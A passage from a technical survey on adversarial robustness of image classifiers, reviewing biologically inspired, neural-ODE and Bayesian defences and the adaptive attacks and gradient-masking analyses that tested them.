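|---|---|---|---|
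| Sigmoid, fully connected | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| ReLU, fully connected | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks with no limit on the size of the change. One ran for up to 30 million steps and still failed to turn a 3 into a 7. They took this as a sign of resistance, but it is better evidence that the attack wasn't working, because the network recognises real 7s, so images it labels as 7 certainly exist. When they gradually blended a 3 into a 7 in another experiment, the network's answer changed along the way.

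Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found the cause by training their own saturated networks and examining the gradients that FGSM relies on. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the original image.

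To get a usable gradient, Brendel and Bethge calculated it on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids. Suppose a unit's input is 5,000. Its output is 1 to within rounding error, and the computed slope is zero. If the copy divides the input by 1,000, the output is 0.993, almost the same, but the slope is 0.0066, which a computer can handle easily. They used FGSM with the copy's gradient to alter the image, then gave the altered image to the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% under ordinary FGSM to 1.7%. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the last layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

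Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would succeed on the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network, but a single step of FGSM defeated both networks they did test.

Nayebi and Ganguli had proposed a second source of resistance that does not depend on vanishing gradients. In saturated networks, as in the brain, most connections are weak and a few are very strong. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear unit's output by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1, that sum is 28 if the weights are spread evenly over 784 pixels, but only 7 if they are spread evenly over 49. The mathematics is correct, but Brendel and Bethge's networks had similarly uneven weights and were still vulnerable to attack.

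### Units that compete

Models of brain circuits often include competition, in which the most active neurons silence the others. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a rule of this kind. In each layer, the $k$ largest values pass through unchanged and all the others become zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

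Their most resistant networks kept the top 10% of each layer.

A tiny change can alter which units win. Suppose a layer produces (0.90, 0.80, 0.79) and $k = 2$, so the next layer receives (0.90, 0.80, 0). If an attacker raises the third value by 0.02, the next layer receives (0.90, 0, 0.81). The weighted sum of a unit there with weights (0, 5, −5) jumps from 4.0 to −4.05. With ReLU, it would have moved only from 0.05 to −0.05. The winners in later layers may then change too, so the output can jump further.

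Xiao and colleagues proved that such changes of winner are common in wide layers with random weights, and that smaller changes to the input trigger them in wider layers. The gradient describes the network only up to the next jump, so it is almost useless to an attacker. Training still works because different training images activate largely different sets of units, and the loss is a sum over many images, so a jump on one image has little effect on the total.

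Xiao and colleagues claimed only to make adversarial inputs hard to find, not to remove them, which is a different aim from that of most proposed architectures. They noted that attackers had already beaten other defences that hide the gradient, often by replacing the part that hides it with a smooth approximation. They argued that this method would fail against their network because the approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer.

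*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* shows that no such approximation is needed. The evaluators first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped around without reliably increasing. They found that it stays nearly constant over a tiny region, then jumps to a new level, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A loss that changes in small jumps can still have an overall trend, as a staircase does. The attack found this trend by estimating the average local slope from 20,000 random changes to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget. It took 100 steps in the estimated directions.

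The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Units | Clean | Strongest original attack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary | k-winners | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial | k-winners | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The last row is the most damaging because it shows that the new units made adversarial training worse. Adversarial training normally gives lasting resistance, but here it gave almost none. PGD could not follow the gradients during training any better than during testing, so the network never learned from strong adversarial inputs.

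In their original experiments, Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks against attacks transferred from another model. The adversarially trained k-winners network scored 73.4%, only slightly more than the ReLU network's 71.0%. The k-winners network's advantage was largely confined to attacks that used its own gradients.

### Dense associative memory

An associative memory stores patterns and recalls the one that best matches an incomplete or damaged input, as a person might recognise a tune from a few notes. In the classic version, the Hopfield network, each stored pattern $\xi^\mu$ pulls the network's state $x$ towards itself. A dense associative memory strengthens the pull of close matches. It moves towards states with low energy, defined as

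$$E(x) = -\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu \cdot x), \qquad F(z) = \max(0,z)^n .$$

The power $n$ controls how far the best match dominates. If two patterns match the input with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the first counts 2.25 times as much as the second when $n = 2$, and about 3,300 times as much when $n = 20$. At the higher power, many weak matches can no longer outweigh a strong one, and the memory acts much like a classifier that picks the nearest stored example.

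Krotov and Hopfield tested the design in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). They started from random noise and changed it until the network was extremely confident in its answer. When $n$ was high, people could recognise the result as an example of the class. Inputs designed to fool networks with a low $n$ did not fool those with a high $n$.

But *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), which describes these experiments, reports that networks with a high $n$ were still fooled by adversarial inputs built against them. The original paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The design resisted transferred inputs, but a white-box attacker would not need to rely on those.

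A newer result concerns a different kind of attack. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) studies an adversary who flips neurons while the memory is recalling a pattern. It predicts that recall survives as long as the share of neurons flipped in each round stays below

$$\rho^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma - n(n-1)\alpha\big),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how closely the starting state matches the pattern and $\alpha$ how full the memory is. For $n = 3$, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the limit is 28.5%. This is useful for judging a memory whose hardware an attacker can disturb, but it gives no guarantee for a classifier whose input changes slightly at every pixel.

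### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first tested whether networks that are more like the brain are better at resisting attacks. They measured how well 30 image classifiers predicted the activity of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques, the first part of the cortex to process images. They then attacked each classifier with PGD. Classifiers that predicted the neurons' activity better tended to be more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85 across all 30 and 0.73 among the 27 without adversarial training.

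It is unclear whether resembling the visual cortex makes a network resistant to adversarial inputs. The three adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any ordinarily trained network, although their training used no brain data, so resistance may instead make a network more like the visual cortex.

To test the reverse, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with a model of this part of the cortex. It has three stages:

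1. A set of fixed filters responds to stripes of various widths and angles in small patches of the image. These are Gabor filters, in which each striped pattern fades towards its edges. Their properties follow the distributions that neuroscientists have measured in real neurons.
2. Half of the 512 channels keep only positive responses. The other half respond to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bands fall.
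3. Random noise is added to each response, with a variance equal to the response itself, as in real neurons.

In a single unit, the noise is typically larger than the signal. The responses are scaled to match those of real neurons, which average 0.324 spikes over 25 milliseconds when an image is present. The corresponding standard deviation of the noise is √0.324, or 0.57.

VOneNet was more resistant to attacks than the ordinary network for all three designs tested, and its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was only slightly lower. On a combined score for attacks and common corruptions such as blur, it beat ordinary networks by 18% and the best competing defence by 3%, but an adversarially trained network did better on attacks alone.

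The attacks were also much weaker than usual. Their largest $\ell_\infty$ budget was 1/255, a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, and their smallest was 1/1020, less than the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Dapello and colleagues chose the smallest budgets to reveal differences between undefended networks, which is reasonable for studying what makes a network more like the brain. But the results cannot show how VOneNet would perform at the standard budget.

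Noise can make gradients unreliable, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of PGD. They also confirmed that accuracy fell to 0% as the allowed perturbation grew and that more steps made the attack stronger. These results make severe gradient masking less likely, though ten gradients may be too few to average out noise this large.

The researchers then separated the effects of the noise and the filters. The noise accounted for much of the resistance, but the two together provided more than the sum of their separate contributions. Much of the resistance remained when the researchers kept the noise on during training and switched it off only during the attack. They concluded that training with noise had made the later layers rely on more stable features. If so, part of the benefit comes from how the network learns rather than from its structure.

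The choice of filters also affects robustness. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the filters for the finest stripes makes VOneNet less resistant to white-box attacks but more resistant to blur. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that filters with evenly distributed properties gave 8.72% less robustness than filters that match real neurons. That comparison used image corruptions, so it doesn't establish that a closer match to the brain helps against an attacker.

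### Spiking networks

Spiking networks copy the way biological neurons communicate, which is through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most other artificial units output a number that varies smoothly. At each time step, a spiking unit adds its inputs to a stored value called its membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets the potential.

Spiking units could hide small input changes from the next layer. Suppose a unit spikes when its potential reaches 1, and it receives 0.40 at every step. Its potential goes from 0.40 to 0.80 to 1.20, so it spikes at the third step. If an attacker raises the input to 0.45, the unit still spikes at the third step, and the next layer receives the same signal. But if the input is already 0.49, raising it to 0.50 moves the spike to the second step. An attacker can look for units where a small change in input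 would shift the spike like this.

Spikes also hide the gradient, because a unit's output is either 0 or 1 and its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. To train the network, researchers replace the true slope with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient, much as de Alfaro did for RBFI units. A common choice is a triangle that peaks at the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a triangle that falls to zero at a distance of 1, the surrogate slope is 0.7 at a potential of 0.7 and zero at a potential of 2.5.

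Attackers also need a surrogate gradient, and their success depends on which one they choose. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the common practice of attacking with the surrogate used in training can give "a false sense of security". A surrogate that works well for training may give an attacker a poor search direction, or may be zero for most of the units that matter. Its evaluation runs each attack with several surrogates in turn and counts the image as misclassified if the attack succeeds with any of them. It also uses Square Attack and an attack designed for spiking networks that approximates their average firing rates.

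This is a better test, but its main PGD attack took only ten steps with each surrogate. The attacks that defeated the k-winners networks took 100 steps, each estimated much more carefully. Testing only standard surrogates may also miss a more effective one. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a surrogate that adapts to the membrane potentials of the network under attack, so the attacker does not need to know which surrogate the network's designers used in training.

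Spiking networks are also vulnerable to changes in timing, a weakness that networks for still images lack. Some take their input from event cameras, which report changes in brightness as a stream of timed signals. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) presents attacks that alter the timing of spikes. A limit on changes to pixel values doesn't restrict how far an attacker may shift a spike in time, so a network that resists one kind of change may not resist the other.

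### Looking at several resolutions at once

The eye is always moving, and even its smallest involuntary movements shift the image by more than the finest detail it can resolve, so the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggested in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that this helps people resist adversarial attacks, and built a classifier that imitates it.

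The classifier makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and feeds all four to the network at once.

The second part of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each layer of an ordinary network and found that an attack on the final output mostly fooled only the classifiers on the last few layers. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still classified it as a dog. The design therefore combines the predictions from the layers by vote. However, the finding doesn't show that the middle layers would resist an attack on the combined prediction, which would target them too.

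To stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result, they combined the votes with a method called CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest class score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest of the resulting scores from all that class's scores.
3. Give the class its middle score, or the third highest when combining layers of one network.

Suppose three equally good classifiers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and an attacker has fooled only the third. The averages are 3 and 8.7, so a simple mean gives "dog". The first step of CrossMax changes the scores to (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The second step changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The middle scores are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax gives "cat".

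Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks without adversarial training and reported 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best models on RobustBench at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, the reported figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been the highest on both datasets.

The lead on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training is doubtful even on their own figures. They also list accuracies of 40.63% and 37.32% for the two attacks in the version of AutoAttack they used, and the second is lower than the best RobustBench model's accuracy. The 48.16% seems to come from classifying the attacked images again. Because the classifier is partly random, some images that fooled it the first time would not fool it again.

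They offered a second kind of evidence. When they changed an image to make their classifier assign it to a particular class, the changes often looked like that class to people. They proposed that a model whose adversarial inputs make sense to people will also resist them.

### The dispute over the ensemble

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the public code and found strong signs of gradient masking. The loss changed erratically from point to point, mostly because of the random noise and shifts. As a test, they also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial input nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

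Their own attack removed each obstacle in turn. They replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, attacked this easier version and tested the resulting images on the real classifier. They also averaged each gradient over many random versions of the input. The table gives the accuracy after the attack on 100 test images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
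| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … through a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, probably because CrossMax takes each class's score mainly from one layer at a time, so the gradient leaves out most of the others. Averaging was also important, and the attack kept improving up to about 100 samples per step, ten times as many as Dapello and colleagues had used on VOneNet.

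Some of the changes that fooled the classifier looked meaningful, such as a cat becoming more like a dog, but others did not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the changes that fool a model can make sense to people even when the model has little resistance to adversarial inputs.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the way the attack restarted. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change every pixel by up to 8/255 from where the previous round had ended, instead of from the original image. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could in principle reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table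 come from their corrected version. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

Fort also ran his own attack within the correct budget and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. His classifier used all 54 layers of the network and was stronger than the public demonstration model attacked in the first evaluation. His note doesn't give the number of images or the details of the attack, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between his figure and the corrected 13.8% is due to a better classifier or a weaker attack.

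Both sides now agree that the classifier has some resistance and that attacks designed for it succeed much more often than AutoAttack. They have not settled how resistant the best version is, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger models or the adversarially trained ones behind the highest claims, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them. The public version's corrected accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 11.3%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 44.04% under AutoAttack with the same perturbation limit, so the public version is no substitute for adversarial training.

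They also disagree about what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in 2024, Fort showed two images that had fooled his classifier within the 8/255 budget. It had labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same wrong answers. Fort argues that such changes alter what the image shows, so a benchmark should not count them all as failures. Two images and a short list of answers are not enough to show how often this happens. To find out, more people would need to label images with many of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found, without a list to choose from.

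## Neural differential equations and Bayesian networks

Two other proposals draw on mathematics rather than biology. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) classifies an input by transforming it continuously, and a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks that fit the same data.

### Classification as a flow

A residual network updates its features $z$ in steps, $z_{k+1} = z_k + f(z_k)$. A neural ODE makes these steps infinitely small:

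$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t), t), \qquad z(0) = z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z(T).$$

The trained function $f_\theta$ gives the speed and direction of movement at every point, and a numerical solver follows the path from time 0 to time $T$, usually 1. The simplest solver, Euler's method, moves in straight steps of fixed length. One Euler step of length 1 is the same as a residual block.

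In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) expected these models to resist small changes to the input because the paths that inputs follow never cross. If each input is represented by a single number, the path of a slightly altered input must stay between the paths of its neighbours on either side.

Paths in a neural ODE can spread apart without crossing. If $dz/dt = 5z$, two paths that start 0.01 apart are 1.48 apart at time 1. With two or more features, paths can also pass around each other, so a path is no longer confined between its neighbours. By Grönwall's inequality, a flow can magnify a distance by at most $e^{LT}$ over time $T$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f_\theta$ with respect to $z$. At $T = 1$, that factor is 2.7 for $L = 1$ and 148 for $L = 5$. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) therefore proposed controlling $L$, which turns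 the neural ODE into another network with limited sensitivity.

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks that had about as many parameters. The table gives accuracy under PGD after training with random noise, measured only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Convolutional | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
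| MNIST | 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 3/255 | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The neural ODE did much better than the convolutional network on digits, but only about one percentage point better on larger photographs. Its solver applied the middle layers ten times, once per Euler step, while the convolutional network applied the matching layers once, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Even on MNIST, the neural ODE's 13.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3 is far below the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Anumasa and Srijith, 2021) also found neural ODEs more robust than residual networks, but "still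 far away" from what many vision tasks require.

### A stable flow and its solver

A flow is stable in Lyapunov's sense if paths that start close enough together stay close forever. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a flow to have this property. It moves two sets of features, $x$ and $z$, together:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z).$$

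Here $\sigma$ is an increasing activation function and $\gamma$ is a small damping factor. Without them, the flow is a rotation, which preserves the distance between any two starting points.

Their theorem gives no minimum size for the safe distance, which could be far smaller than any usual perturbation budget. It also requires a positive $\gamma$, but they set $\gamma$ to 0 in their experiments. The proof relies on the eigenvalues of the flow's local linear approximation, which determine stability for linear systems but not for non-linear ones in general.

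The first test results were still impressive. SONet uses stable blocks throughout, while SOBlock uses one only as the first layer of a small residual network. Huang and colleagues trained both on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared them with a residual network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
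|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Both stable networks had much higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and also beat it under PGD with 20 steps, but adversarial training beat both in the last two columns. SPSA, which uses no gradients, was the weakest attack on the TRADES network but far stronger than PGD on the stable networks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

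Huang and colleagues attributed the models' apparent robustness to the adaptive solver, which estimates its own error at each step and adjusts the length of the next. A small change to the image therefore changes where the solver stops along the path. In one example, the first stop moved from time 0.262 to 0.244 during a PGD attack. With fixed-step solvers, accuracy under PGD was 0% for both SOBlock and an ordinary neural ODE. With an adaptive solver, accuracy after 20 PGD steps was as high as 71.20% for SOBlock and 42.69% for the ordinary neural ODE.

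The solver may be only part of the explanation. When Huang and colleagues made the error tolerance 100 times stricter, the step lengths varied less, but SOBlock still kept 63.87% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack also computes gradients through the adaptive solver, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero. PGD's cross-entropy loss may therefore also contribute, as it did for the CIFAR-10 model whose large logits interfered with one of AutoAttack's attacks.

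The explanation also does not cover Yan and colleagues' results, because their solver used fixed steps. They found a modest gain under an ordinary PGD attack, and Huang and colleagues' tests do not rule out that gain at those attack budgets.

### Layers that solve for a fixed point

A deep equilibrium model applies the same layer again and again until its output stops changing. The result is a fixed point $z^*$ that satisfies

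$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

A model whose state $z$ converges to a fixed point of $f$ can still be sensitive to its input $x$. If $f$ magnifies changes in $z$ by at most $a < 1$ and changes in $x$ by at most $b$, a change in $x$ can move the fixed point by up to $b/(1-a)$ times as much. When $a = 0.9$, this factor is $10b$.

The exact gradient requires solving a second system of equations, so programs often approximate it. One shortcut differentiates only the last application of the layer and treats the earlier result as constant. This can point an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a pixel $p$ affects two features, $z_1 = 0.9z_1 + p$ and $z_2 = 2p$, and the class score is $z_1 - z_2$. At the fixed point, $z_1 = 10p$, so the score is $8p$ and its true slope is 8. The shortcut gives $z_1$ a slope of 1, so the score's slope becomes $1 - 2 = -1$. To lower the score, FGSM would then brighten the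 pixel when it should darken it.

Differentiating through the last three applications gives $z_1$ a slope of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ and the score a slope of 0.71, which has the right sign. An evaluator should therefore check whether a more exact gradient strengthens the attack before treating a failed attack as evidence of resistance.

### Averaging over possible networks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior:

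$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well the weights $w$ fit the data $D$. To classify an image, the program draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting predictions.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates it best but in practice can handle only a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and works for larger networks.

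The hope for resistance is that the sampled networks agree on real images but disagree elsewhere. An attack that fools one of them might not fool the average. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, went further and argued that the average gradient vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big] = 0 .$$

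Their theorem concerns the limit of very large networks, fully trained on unlimited data, with a prior that favours no particular weights. It applies at almost every point of the surface on which real data lie, which can have far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The argument has three steps:

1. Every sampled network has zero loss on the whole surface, so its gradient can only point away from the surface.
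2. For each such network, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient.
3. The posterior gives both the same weight, so their gradients cancel.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because an opposite network may exist without being equally probable. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) describe the original claim as a conjecture and prove a version of it for infinitely wide layers and data on a flat surface through the origin. Under these assumptions, the average prediction depends on the image $x$ only through its dot products with itself and with the training images. A direction $v$ perpendicular to the surface has a dot product of zero with $x$ and every training image, so a tiny step along $v$ leaves the average prediction unchanged.

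### Two networks whose gradients cancel

Suppose one pixel is black in every training image, so the data say nothing about how a network should react when it brightens. Let $t$ be its brightness. Two networks sampled from the posterior give the correct class these scores, and a score below zero means a wrong answer:

$$s_1 = 1 + 3t - 20t^2, \qquad s_2 = 1 - 3t - 20t^2 .$$

On real images, $t = 0$ and both networks score 1. Their slopes there are 3 and −3, so the average score has zero slope, and FGSM applied to it returns the original image.

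The average score is $1 - 20t^2$, which is −0.8 at $t = 0.3$, so an adversarial input exists well within a budget of 0.3. PGD can find it from a random starting point because the slope is already −0.4 at $t = 0.01$, meaning that brightening the pixel lowers the score.

A vanishing gradient is thus compatible with gradient masking, and the theorem does not exclude adversarial inputs. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. They also note that FGSM could still succeed in practice if the average gradient were tiny but its signs were informative. With a finite number of samples, the gradients rarely cancel exactly. For example, if three of five samples behave like the first network and two like the second, the average slope is 0.6.

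### Attacking Bayes

Carbone and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks kept well over 90% accuracy on MNIST under both FGSM and PGD. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code for that paper and for a 2022 preprint of Bortolussi and colleagues' study. They found three faults in the attacks:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of using the gradient of the loss on the average prediction. Suppose two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and their scores are equally sensitive to the image. Averaging the gradients gives about ten times as much weight to the second network, which the attack has already fooled. The correct gradient gives about nine times as much weight to the first.
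- The code applied softmax twice. A second softmax turns a probability of 100% for one of ten classes into 23%, and a probability of 0% into about 9%. The loss therefore barely distinguishes a confident correct answer from a confident mistake.
- The networks' logits were so large that numerical errors made the gradient zero for many images.

Feng and colleagues corrected the first two faults. To fix the third, they divided the logits by 100 while building the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. Brendel and Bethge had used a similar method to attack saturated networks successfully. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

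| Method | Attack | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

They also checked a Bayesian network that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had trained with an extra penalty in 2021. The original attack computed its gradient on one randomly sampled network and used steps far larger than the budget. Correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD at 0.3 from 3.64% to 0.04%.

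Feng and colleagues trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods, to rule out that only these particular networks were weak. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with HMC kept 0.57% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three Bayesian versions of ResNet18 kept between 4.23% and 5.25%, compared with 4.74% for the ordinary version. They did not test HMC on the larger network because it would have needed too much computation.

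High uncertainty in a Bayesian network's output might still reveal an attack. Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal reported evidence of this in 2018 with images of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues later found that the experiment's code had clipped the noisy comparison images to the wrong range, which made them nearly identical and the network's uncertainty about them very low. With this and other errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

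Researchers tested Bayesian neural networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, averaging the accuracy as the networks rejected more of their least certain answers. Random rejection would score about 50%. Against an attack that first changed the label and then reduced the uncertainty, the CIFAR-10 networks scored about 20% because they rejected mostly clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on MNIST scored 60.16%, slightly better than random.

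### Whether the two studies disagree

The final version of Bortolussi and colleagues' study, first available online in April 2024, still reports that Bayesian networks are more robust than ordinary ones. Its main comparison differs from Feng and colleagues' own tests in several ways.

| | Bortolussi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST budget | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST budget | 0.05 | 0.1 |
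| Gradient | average over 50 networks | loss of the average of 10 networks |
| PGD steps | 15 | 40 |
| Architecture | one hidden layer of 512 units | four-layer convolutional network, ResNet18 |

Both sets of results can be accurate, because a real difference between networks is more likely to appear with budgets a half or a third as large. However, Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on their own networks and found no significant advantage for the Bayesian ones.

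The journal study's attack is the weaker of the two because it still averages gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues noticed that PGD and Carlini-Wagner were hardly more successful than FGSM against the Bayesian networks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Their best answer to that concern is a test with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. ZOO was also much less effective against Bayesian networks, especially those trained with HMC. But estimated gradients can vanish for the same reasons as computed ones, such as when the average score is flat around the original image. Running Feng and colleagues' corrected attack on the journal study's networks, at its smaller budgets and from random starting points, would show how much of the reported advantage is real.

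## Why measured gains often vanish under stronger attacks

Researchers disagree about Bayesian networks and many other alternative architectures because a failed attack can mean either that no adversarial input exists within the perturbation budget or that the attack missed one. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to find out why the attack failed.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, against stronger attacks. Seven had appeared resistant because they masked their gradients. A network can learn to do this during training, but the masking in these seven came from their design. They called this kind of masking "obfuscated gradients", divided it into three types and found a way around each.

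### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it does not exist or is wrong. Rounding can cause this, and so can numerical errors, such as when an RBF unit's output is too small for the computer to store.

Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. It rounds the pixel down to a multiple of 0.1, which gives $q(x) = \lfloor 10x \rfloor / 10$, and computes the score

$$s(x) = 0.45 - q(x).$$

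The classifier answers "dark" if the score is positive and "bright" if it is negative. A pixel of 0.42 rounds down to 0.4, so its score is 0.05 and the answer is "dark". The score changes only where the rounded value jumps, so the gradient at 0.42 is zero and FGSM returns the pixel unchanged. But raising the pixel by only 0.08, to 0.50, lowers the score to −0.05 and changes the answer to "bright".

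The attacker can get around this by replacing the slope of the staircase with the slope of a smooth function close to it. Here $q(x)$ is roughly $x$, which has a slope of 1, so the score has an approximate slope of −1 and the attacker should brighten the pixel. Steps of 0.02 take the pixel to 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50, and the fourth step changes the answer. This method is called BPDA, and Chen and colleagues later used it to attack their diffusion classifier.

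The attacker uses the smooth stand-in only to choose a direction and still computes the score with the real classifier. If $x$ also replaced $q(x)$ in the score, the score would turn negative at 0.46 and the attack would stop while the real classifier still output "dark". Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both purposes made their attacks much weaker or completely ineffective.

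An attacker can also do without a stand-in by comparing scores at inputs that are farther apart. Between 0.42 and 0.52 the score falls by 0.1, an average slope of −1. Averaging over a wider region in this way defeated the k-winners networks.

### Stochastic gradients

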